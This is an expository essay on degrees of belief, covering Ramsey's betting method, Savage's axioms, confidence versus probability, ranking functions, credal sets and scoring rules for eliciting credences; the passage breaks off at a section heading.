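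h·u(concert) + (1 − h)·u(cinema) = h·u(cinema) + (1 − h)·u(concert).

Since she values the two prizes differently, this holds only if h = 0.5.

Next we use the coin to measure Maria's desires. We set u(concert) at 1 and u(cinema) at 0, a choice as arbitrary as 100 and 0 for the boiling and freezing points of water. If she is indifferent between a dinner out and a coin toss for concert or cinema, the dinner has a utility of 0.5, halfway between the two. A prize she values as much as a toss for concert or dinner has a utility of 0.75, and one she values as much as a toss for dinner or cinema has a utility of 0.25. With enough prizes, we can keep halving the intervals until the scale is as fine as we need.

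Finally, we offer Maria a gamble on rain: the concert if it rains and the dinner if it doesn't. Suppose that she is indifferent between this gamble and the certainty of a prize at 0.85 on her scale. If r is her credence in rain, then 0.85 = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.5, and so

r = (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

In general, if a person is indifferent between a sure prize Z and the gamble "X if A, Y if not", and prefers X to Y, then

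cr(A) = [u(Z) − u(Y)] / [u(X) − u(Y)].

The arbitrary choice of scale doesn't affect the answer. If we multiply every value by 9 and add 1, the values become 10 for the concert, 5.5 for the dinner and 8.65 for the sure prize. The formula gives (8.65 − 5.5)/(10 − 5.5), which is still 0.7.

The choice of prizes must not matter either. A gamble on rain for the concert or the cinema should be worth 0.7 to Maria. If it is worth only 0.6, her choices imply two different credences and the method fails. Ramsey therefore sketched a representation theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for the method to work. In Elliott's version, a person must be able to rank all the relevant gambles, must rank them transitively, and must treat gambles on the same claim consistently whatever the prizes. There must also be enough prizes to fill the gaps in the scale. If these conditions hold, each claim gets exactly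 one credence.

Nobody's preferences are this precise. Ramsey knew this and did not work out the mathematics in full, because he thought it would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. Elliott shows that weaker conditions still give useful bounds. If Maria prefers the gamble for concert or cinema to a sure prize valued at 0.69, but prefers a sure prize valued at 0.75 to the gamble, her credence in rain is between 0.69 and 0.75.

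The prizes must also be worth the same to Maria whether or not it rains. If the concert is outdoors, she will want it less in the rain, and the formula's result will reflect both how likely she thinks rain is and her dislike of getting wet. Even the coin isn't perfectly neutral, since heads matters to her once she has a gamble on it. Bradley handles this by requiring only that heads make no difference to her attitude to other claims, leaving gambles aside. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a representation theorem that doesn't need neutral claims.

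The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that Ramsey's method, too, changes the beliefs it is meant to measure. Some of the gambles are fanciful, such as sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. To treat this as a real option, Maria would have to believe that someone can tie the weather to a coin. Bradley suggests asking her only which arrangement she would prefer to be true. Behaviourists would reject this method because it relies on introspection, but Maria doesn't have to report a degree of belief.

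A larger assumption is that people follow expected utility theory. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, people weight outcomes by an adjusted version of their credences. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain might give it a weight of 0.6, and Ramsey's formula would then give 0.6 even with the right utility scale. Elliott replies that similar theorems exist for many rival theories of choice, so one can replace the rule and keep the general method. But the number we get then depends on which theory of choice is correct. In 1926, Ramsey regarded expected utility theory as a useful approximation. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* drops the psychological reading and treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

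### What Savage added

Most later decision theory descends from the American statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Ramsey's gambles have two outcomes each, but most real decisions have many. Savage treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state the world might be in. Leaving the coat at home, for example, leads to a soaking if there is heavy rain, damp hair if there is drizzle, and a comfortable walk if it is dry. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, then there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that the person weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

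Σ P(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)·u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s.

Savage also wanted axioms that a reasonable person would accept without already believing in expected utility. The best known is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome when it rains, Maria should choose between them by their outcomes when it doesn't. Bradley thinks Savage does better than Ramsey here, because some of Ramsey's axioms have little appeal except as conditions for measurement.

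Savage's approach requires a strong assumption, that an outcome is equally desirable in every state. Bradley's counterexample is hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening and sickly in summer heat. The assumption also affects the credences we infer from choices. Suppose that Maria is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it doesn't. On Savage's assumption, her credence in rain is 0.5. But if money is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, because she will need a taxi, her credence is 1/3, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Her choices among bets of this kind would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which credence is right.

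Savage's framework also includes acts that combine any state with any outcome, however odd the pairing. Because states can't determine which act a person chooses, Savage's theorem gives Maria no credence about what she will do.

### Different numbers for the same choices

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that preferences which fit expected utility theory also fit other theories with different numbers for belief. For example, we can multiply each of Maria's credences by 9 and add 1, so that rain goes from 0.7 to 7.3 and no rain from 0.3 to 3.7. We then change her rule for choosing so that she subtracts 1 from each number before using it as a weight. The gamble for concert or dinner, which was worth 0.85, is now worth 6.3 × 1 + 2.7 × 0.5 = 7.65, or nine times as much. The value of every other gamble is also multiplied by nine, so her preferences stay the same. Zynda suggested that one response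 would be to treat as real only what the two sets of numbers share, which he took to be their order.

Elliott thinks this is the wrong lesson, because Zynda changed the rule along with the numbers. If we measure mass in pounds instead of kilograms, the formula relating force to mass and acceleration needs an extra factor, but nobody concludes that masses can only be ranked. Under the rule of expected utility, 0.7 is the only number that fits Maria's preferences about rain. The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, but once we adopt it and the rule, the difference between 0.7 and 0.6 is a real difference in how her beliefs and desires combine. At 0.7 she would choose a bet that pays £1 if it rains over one that pays £2 if it doesn't, while at 0.6 she would choose the £2 bet.

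Eriksson and Hájek object to preference-based accounts with the example of a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk has no preferences from which to derive a credence, but could surely think rain more likely than snow. This would be impossible if credences were just patterns of preference. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should take "degree of belief" as a primitive notion, understood through its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision rather than defined in other terms.

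Elliott agrees that credences are not merely preferences, but denies that Ramsey's method implies that they are. The monk can be in a state that typically affects choices in a certain way, and that would affect the monk's choices if the monk began to care about outcomes. Rabinowicz and Eriksson favour a similar account, on which beliefs are inner states that both track the truth and guide action. Taking credence as primitive is compatible with much of this. We then don't need to define credence, but we still have to explain why 0.7 describes Maria better than 0.6, and her preferences can explain it.

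### Comparisons without choices

The monk can still compare claims. Some theorists therefore start from judgements of the form "A is at least as likely as B", written A ≽ B, and ask when a probability function can match all of them. One condition is that if C excludes both A and B, then

A ≽ B if and only if (A or C) ≽ (B or C).

If Maria thinks Argo is at least as likely to win as Bella, she must think "Argo or Comet" is at least as likely as "Bella or Comet".

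In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave conditions that hold exactly when at least one probability function matches a person's comparisons among a finite set of claims. The person must be able to compare any two claims, must rank no claim below a contradiction, and must rank a certainty above a contradiction. The last condition concerns two equally long lists, paired claim by claim, that are bound to contain the same number of truths. If the person finds the claim on the first list at least as likely as its partner in every pair but the last, then in the last pair they must find the claim on the second list at least as likely as its partner.

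But there may be many such functions. Suppose that tomorrow will be rainy, cloudy but dry, or sunny. Maria thinks rain more likely than the other two together, and cloud more likely than sun. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fit her comparisons, but so do 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All we know about her credence in rain is that it is above one half, which isn't enough to determine whether she should take £1 if it rains or £2 if it doesn't.

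Richer comparisons can determine the number. Suppose Maria also considers a lottery with ten tickets, one of which will win, and thinks every ticket is equally likely to win, so each must have a probability of 0.1. If she finds rain exactly as likely as a win for one of the first seven tickets, her credence in rain must be 0.7. Elliott calls a general condition of this kind scalability. It requires that we can reach each of the most specific possibilities by repeatedly dividing certainty into equally likely parts. A possibility that is as likely as all the others together gets 1/2, one that is half as likely as that gets 1/4, and so on. Scalability guarantees unique numbers, though some sets of comparisons yield unique numbers without it.

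The comparative approach requires no theory of choice, but it requires a person to be good at logic. John, who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, gets no numbers from Scott's theorem. Elliott relaxes the conditions to allow some mistakes of this kind, but describes the result as a modest step.

Ramsey's method can handle John more easily, because it measures his credence in each claim separately, using gambles on that claim. His choices might give 0.4 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.3 for "bank teller". The basic method requires only that his credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. Ramsey needed further assumptions to prove that credences also add up across different claims, as the probability axioms require. Elliott prefers to base credences on decisions partly because this method allows for credences like John's, although he accepts that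 comparisons may suit other purposes better.

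## Must a degree of belief be a probability?

Most theorists assume that the number they infer from choices or comparisons is also what people talk about when they say how confident they are. Savage described probability as a measure of a person's confidence that a claim is true. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, uses "degree of belief", "degree of confidence" and "credence" as names for a single attitude. On this view, for any person x and claim p,

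how confident x is that p = how likely x thinks it is that p.

Jeremy Goodman argues in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* that the two are different, but he gives an example of how ordinary conversation supports equating them. Alice asks Bob what the capital of Spain is, and Bob says he doesn't know but thinks it is Madrid or Barcelona. Alice can then ask how confident he is that it is one of the two, or how likely he thinks that is, and it is hard to hear a difference between the questions.

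Cariani and colleagues found that some people hear "I am confident that it will rain" as roughly equivalent to "I think it is likely that it will rain", while others hear it as stronger. The stronger reading may only mean that "confident" has a higher threshold than "likely" on the same scale. To argue against equating confidence with probability, one would need to find differences that a threshold can't explain.

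### Three cases against the equation

Petra, Quinn and Rita are about to race, and Bob has bet on Quinn. Alice tells him that Carl, an experienced coach, thinks Petra will win. Bob can sensibly ask how confident Carl is that Petra will win, or how likely Carl thinks it is that Quinn will. But "How confident is he that Quinn will win?" sounds wrong, because it seems to assume that Carl has some confidence that Quinn will win. If confidence were probability, the question would sound fine, since Carl presumably gives Quinn some chance.

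Goodman concludes that people have a degree of confidence only in claims they think are true. A milder conclusion, that they lack one only in claims they think are false, has a consequence that sounds contradictory. Someone who holds one ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery may stop short of thinking that it will lose. On the milder view, their degree of confidence in losing would be 0.99, which is enough to count as confident in many conversations. They would then be confident of losing without thinking that they will lose. This argument won't persuade anyone who takes the weak view of belief, on which the holder does think the ticket will lose.

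The next case concerns Juan, who thinks it 90% likely that he weighs at least 75 kg and 90% likely that he weighs at most 77 kg. That leaves 0.1 for a weight below 75 and 0.1 for a weight above 77, so the probability that he is between the two is 0.8. If being confident requires 0.85, the equation implies that Juan is confident of each bound but not confident that his weight lies between them. Describing him this way sounds like a contradiction. Goodman proposes a closure rule that would explain why:

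If x is confident to at least degree d that p, and to at least degree d that q, then x is confident to at least degree d that p and q.

If someone believes each of two claims to degree 0.9, this rule also assigns 0.9 to their conjunction. Under the probability axioms, the conjunction's probability can be as low as 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

In the last case, Joey expects Nouran Gohar to win a squash tournament. He says he is fairly confident of this, and even more confident that the winner will be either Gohar or El Sherbini. Many people infer that El Sherbini is his second guess. The equation doesn't support this inference, because adding any player with a chance of winning would raise the probability. If the equation held, the second half of Joey's remark would also be too obvious to be worth saying.

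Not everyone shares these judgements. Goodman describes the ones about Joey as subtle and disputed, and uses them to illustrate the theory rather than to prove it. Speakers also disagree about whether Deb can be equally confident that she will show up tomorrow and that she will show up the next day, but less confident that she will show up on both days. People used to thinking in probabilities may reject some of the other judgements too. Most of the speakers Goodman consulted agreed with those, but the check was informal.

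### Confidence as truth in every plausible case

Goodman keeps the word "every" from Hintikka's definition of belief, but uses a different set of worlds for each degree of confidence. Someone is confident of a claim to at least degree d if the claim is true in every world in the set for d.

To build these sets, we rank the possible answers to the question under discussion by probability and add them one at a time, starting with the most probable. Suppose Carl gives Petra a 0.5 probability of winning, Quinn 0.3 and Rita 0.2. The first set contains the worlds where Petra wins and has a probability of 0.5. Adding the worlds where Quinn wins raises the probability to 0.8, and adding those where Rita wins raises it to 1. Carl's degree of confidence in a claim is the probability of the largest of these sets in which the claim is true in every world. If the claim is false in any world in the first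 set, he has no degree of confidence in it.

| Claim | Probability | Degree of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Petra will win | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Petra or Quinn will win | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Petra or Rita will win | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Quinn will win | 0.3 | none |

"Petra or Rita will win" is true throughout the first set but not the second, so Carl's confidence in it is only 0.5. Joey's remark works the same way. Adding another player to "Gohar will win" raises his confidence only if that player is next in his ranking.

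The closure rule follows because if two claims are both true throughout a set, so is their conjunction. In Juan's case, the most probable answer, at 0.8, is a weight between 75 and 77 kg, and the other two possibilities are equally probable. Each bound is true throughout the first set but not throughout the next, so his confidence is 0.8 in each bound and in both together. The account removes the contradiction by lowering his confidence in each bound from 0.9, not by raising his confidence in the conjunction. On this account, confidence in a claim can be lower than its probability but never higher.

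Confidence and probability usually coincide because people who answer a question normally offer one of these sets. Carl might say "Petra" or "Petra or Quinn", but "Petra or Rita" would be a strange prediction. In Goodman's example, Ann will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. "Just one" and "at most five" are reasonable guesses about how many tosses she will need, with probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.97. "Not two" is an odd guess. Its probability is 0.75, but Ann's confidence in it is only 0.5, because it leaves out "two", the next most likely answer after "one". If we ask instead whether she will need exactly two tosses, "no" is the most probable answer, and her confidence in it is 0.75. Her confidence therefore depends on the question as well as on her state of mind.

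This account has trouble with some ordinary comparisons. "Carl is more confident that Petra will win than that Quinn will" sounds fine, but the account gives Carl no degree of confidence that Quinn will win, so there is nothing to compare. It also can't describe John, who is confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller but not that she is a bank teller, because if the first claim is true throughout a set, so is the second. The states-based account of Cariani and colleagues handles both cases.

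The preface paradox is a problem for the closure rule, since an author may be confident of each claim in a book but not of all of them together. Goodman offers a version of the account in which some possibilities can't be ranked against each other, even as equally plausible. Suppose an author makes two claims on unrelated subjects and gives 0.8 to both being true, 0.1 to only the first being true and 0.1 to only the second. If the two possible mistakes can't be ranked, we can add either one to the first set, where both claims are true, without adding the other. The author's confidence is then 0.9 in each claim and 0.8 in both, which the probability axioms allow. Closure still holds for claims that answer a single question, such as how much Juan weighs.

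Goodman's account is a theory of what "confident" means. It keeps subjective probabilities and doesn't change what anyone should bet on. Carl's probability of 0.3 for Quinn can still guide his bets and change with new evidence.

### Ranking functions

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced a theory in 1983 that uses no probabilities at all. A ranking function κ gives each claim a whole number, or infinity, for how firmly a person disbelieves it. A rank of 0 means that the person doesn't disbelieve the claim, and infinity means that they consider it impossible. With W for the set of all possibilities, the rules are:

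- κ(W) = 0, and κ of a contradiction is infinite.
- κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).

Since "A or not-A" covers every possibility, at least one of A and not-A must have rank 0, so nobody can disbelieve both. To believe A is to disbelieve not-A, and the firmness of the belief is κ(not-A). If A and not-A both have rank 0, the person suspends judgement.

Suppose Carl gives rank 0 to Petra's winning, 2 to Quinn's and 3 to Rita's. He then believes with firmness 2 that Quinn will lose and with firmness 3 that Rita will lose. The claim that both will lose is false if either wins. That possibility has rank 2, the lower of the two ranks, so he believes the claim with firmness 2. A conjunction is always as firm as its weaker part. Goodman's closure rule has the same effect. In the table above, Carl's confidence is 0.5 that Quinn will lose, 0.8 that Rita will, and 0.5 that both will.

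Ranks also change with evidence. If Carl hears that Petra has withdrawn, he subtracts 2, the rank of that news, from the ranks of the remaining possibilities. Quinn's winning now has rank 0 and Rita's has rank 1, so he believes that Quinn will win. Someone with a credence of 1 in Petra's winning could not use the usual rule for learning to revise it, because that rule would require dividing by zero.

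The main objection is that ranks don't determine how to choose. Like a bare ordering of claims by likelihood, they give Carl no weights for the prizes in a bet. Ranks also ignore how many ways a claim could be true, so a hundred possibilities at rank 3 together still have rank 3. The usual reply is that ranking theory covers what to believe and how to revise beliefs, and that probabilities can guide decisions. It is also unclear where the ranks come from. Spohn admits he chose the ranks in one example arbitrarily, but points out that probabilities there would be just as arbitrary. In principle we could measure ranks, up to a choice of unit, by observing how a person gives up beliefs.

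*What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) reports six experiments that tested the theory by having people give ranks of disbelief to claims about everyday life and games of chance. Participants avoided disbelieving both a claim and its negation in every task except a lottery. But they gave "A or B" roughly the average of the ranks they gave A and B, when the theory requires the smaller of the two. If Carl did this, he would disbelieve "Quinn or Rita will win" with rank 2.5, more firmly than he disbelieves "Quinn will win", even though the first claim is true whenever the second is. This resembles the mistake people make about Linda, so people's judgments break the rules for ranks as well as the rules for probabilities.

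### Beliefs too indefinite for one number

We can also keep the probability axioms but represent a degree of belief with more than one number. If 0.75 seems a reasonable credence that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080, it is hard to say what would be wrong with 0.7497. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to motivate credal sets, which are sets of probability functions. We can picture a credal set as a committee whose members each have exact credences. A claim's lower probability is the lowest credence any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

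Suppose you have seen one coin land heads on half of a hundred tosses, and know nothing about the bias of another. A single credence in heads would probably be 0.5 for both coins. A credal set can give 0.5 for the familiar coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the unfamiliar one. Defenders of single credences reply that new evidence would change the two credences by different amounts. If you start by treating every bias as equally likely, seeing one head moves your credence for the unfamiliar coin from 0.5 to 0.67, but one more head moves your credence for the familiar coin only to about 0.505. This accounts for the difference in evidence, but doesn't explain why you might prefer to bet on the familiar coin before seeing another toss.

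Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which such preferences conflict with any single set of credences. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each winning bet pays £90.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| red | £30 | £30 |
| blue | £0 | £60 |
| red or yellow | £30 | £90 |
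| blue or yellow | £60 | £60 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Write r, b and y for a person's credences in the three colours. If the person maximises expected value, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r, so no credences satisfy both.

A credal set can give red a probability of exactly 1/3 and let blue range from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. If people choose the bet with the highest minimum expected value, they will choose red over blue (£30 against £0) and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" (£60 against £30). But this result depends on the choice rule as well as the credal set. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) argues that credal sets can make Ellsberg's choices permissible, but can't explain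 a definite preference for them without some further element.

The choices may not reveal indefinite beliefs. People may suspect whoever offers a bet has arranged the urn against them, and a model with ordinary probabilities can then produce the same pattern. Go and Anderson found that the pattern was much weaker when participants gave ranks of disbelief than when they bet, which suggests betting itself causes part of it.

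Adam Elga's objection to credal sets involves two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected value anywhere from −£10 to £15, so it seems permissible to refuse either one, but taking both guarantees £5. Elga argued that no rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both. Chandler and others showed that some rules do, and Elga accepted the correction. For example, choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest rules out refusing both, if you know both bets will be offered and plan ahead. Once you have taken the first bet, taking the second turns a possible £10 loss into a certain £5 gain. Other defenders reply that refusing both can be permissible, but this is harder to accept when it means giving up a certain £5.

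Very wide credal sets also have trouble learning. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and your credence that it favours heads ranges from 0 to 1. After one head, a committee member who started at x moves to

0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)).

This is still 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it takes every value between, so no number of heads will narrow the range. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that evidence can narrow sets that start out nearly as wide. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.5 to 0.99 after one head and 0.9 to 0.999 after two. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), notes that single credences and credal sets generally lead to the same behaviour in the long run, so the choice between them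 matters most when evidence is scarce.

Evidence can even make a range wider. In Roger White's example, X is a claim about which you know nothing. Someone writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, hides which side is heads, and tosses it. Your credence in heads is 0.5. If the coin lands with "X" showing, it has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so your range for heads becomes the same as your range for X, which is 0 to 1. The same happens if "not X" is showing, so you know before you look that looking will widen your range. Defenders of credal sets reply that seeing "X" is relevant to whether the coin landed heads, since anyone already confident of X would take it as strong evidence of heads. But then a wide range can't simply mean a lack of evidence, because you have more evidence after looking than before.

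### Asking "how confident" and "how likely"

Suppose Bob says that the capital of Spain is Madrid. On Goodman's account, he will give the same number whether Alice asks how confident he is in that answer or how likely it is. The wording matters more when she asks about an answer he rejected. If she asks how confident he is that the capital is Barcelona, she may seem to assume that he thinks it is. Someone who wants a probability for every option should therefore ask how likely each one is, since that wording requests a probability directly.

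"How likely" can also be taken as a question about the evidence instead of the person's own state. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who learns that her package has arrived if and only if a mathematical claim is true. She can't tell whether the claim is true, so she is 50% confident that the package has arrived. But she knows that her evidence settles whether it has, because an ideal reasoner could work out whether the claim is true. If asked how likely the package's arrival is given her evidence, she should say that the probability is either 0 or 1, but that she doesn't know which.

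Lennertz nevertheless defends the view that credences are thoughts about how strongly the evidence supports a claim, arguing that Amy can accept a probability of 50% as a guide to action without believing that it is the true probability. Schwarz objects in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* that we can understand someone who bets on a claim and says they are confident of it, while judging that the evidence makes it improbable. Such a person may be irrational, but their confidence is distinct from their judgement of the evidence.

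"How confident" may also refer to a feeling. *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) proposes that confidence is a feeling about one's own thinking, separate from any belief about probability. *I hear you feel confident* argues that people keep track of one another's credences much as they keep track of emotions. Cariani and colleagues observe that someone can be tired without feeling tired, but that it sounds odd to say someone is confident of rain without feeling confident of it. They suggest that people assume the feeling and the state occur together. If one can occur without the other, a student who has twice checked a surprising calculation might think the result 95% likely to be right and still not feel confident of it.

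## How are credences elicited from people, and how well does it work?

People who understand the question "How likely is rain?" may still answer carelessly or give whatever number makes a good impression. Researchers therefore often pay people according to how well their reports fit what happens. Bets can do this, but they can also reward people for hiding their opinions, as de Finetti feared. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, give the example of a bookmaker who must name one price at which an opponent may either buy or sell a bet on a claim, when the opponent already knows whether the claim is true. At any price between 0 and 1, the opponent picks the winning side. The bookmaker does best to name a price of 1 if they think the claim is more likely than not and 0 if they think it is less likely, so the price shows only whether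 their credence is above or below one half. De Finetti later adopted a method with no opponent, in which a forecaster reports a probability and receives a penalty that depends only on the report and the outcome.

### Penalties that favour the truth

Suppose that Maria's credence in rain is 0.7 and that she reports r. Her penalty is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score for a single forecast. The penalty she expects is

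0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = r² − 1.4r + 0.7 = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

A square is never negative, so the expected penalty is smallest when r = 0.7. For any credence p, the expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Maria's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports p. No other report does as well, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

It might seem simpler to charge Maria for the plain distance between her report and the outcome, 1 − r if it rains and r if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is then

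0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r,

which keeps falling as r rises, so she should claim to be certain of rain. Someone with a credence of 0.51 should claim the same.

The logarithmic rule is strictly proper too. The penalty is the negative log of the probability Maria gave to what happened, which is −ln r if it rains and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The slope of her expected penalty is −0.7/r + 0.3/(1 − r), which is zero at r = 0.7.

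| Maria's report | Expected squared penalty | Expected linear penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The two proper rules differ most at the ends of the scale. If Maria's credence is 0.99 and she reports 1, her expected squared penalty rises by only 0.0001, but her expected logarithmic penalty becomes infinite. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, write the logarithmic rule as a score to maximise, a + b log q, where q is the probability given to the actual outcome, so the score is minus infinity if q is 0. This strongly discourages people from calling things impossible, but experimenters cannot collect an infinite fine. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, describe the quadratic rule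 as by far the most popular, perhaps partly because experimenters adopted it early.

The quadratic rule also has a weakness, because it penalises small lies only slightly. If the largest possible penalty is £10 and Maria's credence is 0.7, reporting 0.6 or 0.8 instead costs her an average of 10p.

### Paying in chances instead of money

These derivations assume that Maria cares only about her average payment. Suppose she starts with £100 and loses £100 times the squared penalty. A report of 0.7 leaves her with £91 if it rains and £51 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 leaves her with £75 either way. If she dislikes risk, she may give up a little money on average to bring the two payments closer. If the value of money to her grows with its square root, her best report is about 0.65. An experimenter who sees 0.65 can't tell whether Maria is less sure of rain or averse to risk.

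In theory, lower stakes make people less cautious, but they also give people less reason to think about the answer. Charness and colleagues quote Ramsey's remark that small stakes introduce a "reluctance to bother about trifles". Experimenters can also correct the reports afterwards. They ask Maria to report the probabilities of events whose probabilities everyone knows, and if she reports 0.65 when the probability is 0.7, they read her other reports of 0.65 as 0.7. The extra questions take time and may distract her from the main task.

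The binarized scoring rule deals with caution by paying in chances of a fixed prize:

1. Maria reports 0.7.
2. The experimenter checks the weather and works out her score, which is 1 minus the squared penalty: 0.91 if it rained and 0.51 if it didn't.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Maria wins £100 if the number is no higher than her score, and nothing otherwise.

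Her overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 0.6 or 0.8 would lower it to 0.78. She will get either £100 or nothing, so she should want the best chance of the £100 however much she dislikes risk.

Probability matching, also known as the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, gets the same result in a different way. Maria again reports a number r, and the computer draws a number x between 0 and 1. If x is below r, she gets a bet that pays £100 if it rains. If x is above r, she gets a lottery ticket that pays £100 with probability x.

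Suppose she reports 0.5 and the computer draws 0.6. She gets a ticket with a 60% chance of winning, when by her own lights the bet on rain had a 70% chance. If she reports 0.9 and the computer draws 0.8, she gets the bet at 70% and misses a ticket at 80%. Only a report of 0.7 gives her the better option for every draw. With credence p, her overall chance of winning is

pr + (1 − r²)/2,

which is highest at r = p. For Maria it is 0.745 if she tells the truth and 0.725 if she reports 0.5 or 0.9.

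Experimenters can also present probability matching as an auction, or as a list of choices between the bet on rain and tickets with rising chances of winning. Charness and colleagues think the list is the easiest to understand. No version works for people who dislike unknown odds, like those who avoid betting on blue in Ellsberg's urn. Such a person may think rain is 70% likely but still prefer a ticket with a 65% chance of winning to a bet on rain, and so report 0.65.

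All of these methods need an outcome to compare with the report, so they can't be used to ask how likely it is that God exists. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't need one, the Bayesian truth serum. Each participant gives an opinion and predicts what share of the group will give each opinion. Part of the payment is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of people who gave the participant's opinion divided by the share that the group predicted. If 30% give an opinion and the group predicted 20%, everyone who gave it scores log 1.5, which is above zero. Participants can expect to earn the most by answering honestly if they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, because they will then expect the group to underestimate how common it is. Charness and colleagues doubt that this assumption often holds, and note that experimenters usually just tell participants that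 the truth pays best.

### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

Hossain and Okui (2013) set out the binarized rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, and in their experiment the rule did better than the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) confirmed this result in *Replication*, using a separate group of people for each rule. However, a method can still distort what people report even if it does better than the quadratic rule.

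In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested whether people report more truthfully when they know exactly how the binarized rule pays them. About 60 undergraduates in Pittsburgh took part in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, participants saw the chance (eight in ten, for example) that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one. They then reported how likely it was that the selected urn was red. Because they had been shown the right answer, the researchers counted any other number as a false report. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning $8, and varied what else participants learned about the payment.

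| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Reports moved towards 50% when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the procedure in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
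| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

False reports were almost twice as common with full details as with none. They were off by 17 percentage points on average, so most were not misclicks. With full details, false reports shifted towards 50% more often than towards the nearer end of the scale, but this bias disappeared without details. In another version, participants started without details but saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

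The reason may lie in the payments. When the chance of red is 80%, a truthful report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% gives 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. By giving up one percentage point overall, a participant gains 15 points if the urn turns out to be the less likely one. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. Risk aversion, which the binarized rule is designed to neutralise, did not predict who made false reports. When Danz and colleagues offered the same pairs of chances to 162 other people without mentioning beliefs, most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

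The same participants also revised their reports after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn, a more natural test of belief than copying a number from a screen because they had to work out the answer. When the correct answer was not close to 50% or to certainty, participants given full details of the payment answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. Without details of the payment, men put their chance about 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. With details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, so a researcher who explained the payment in full could have missed the difference in confidence.

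The participants who weren't given the payment details still knew that they could win money and that accuracy would help, so their results support saying less about the payment but don't show that payment is useless. Charness and colleagues point out that if people tell the truth because the experimenter says it pays, the method depends on the experimenter's credibility, and the exact payment formula hardly matters.

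### Paid reports and plain questions

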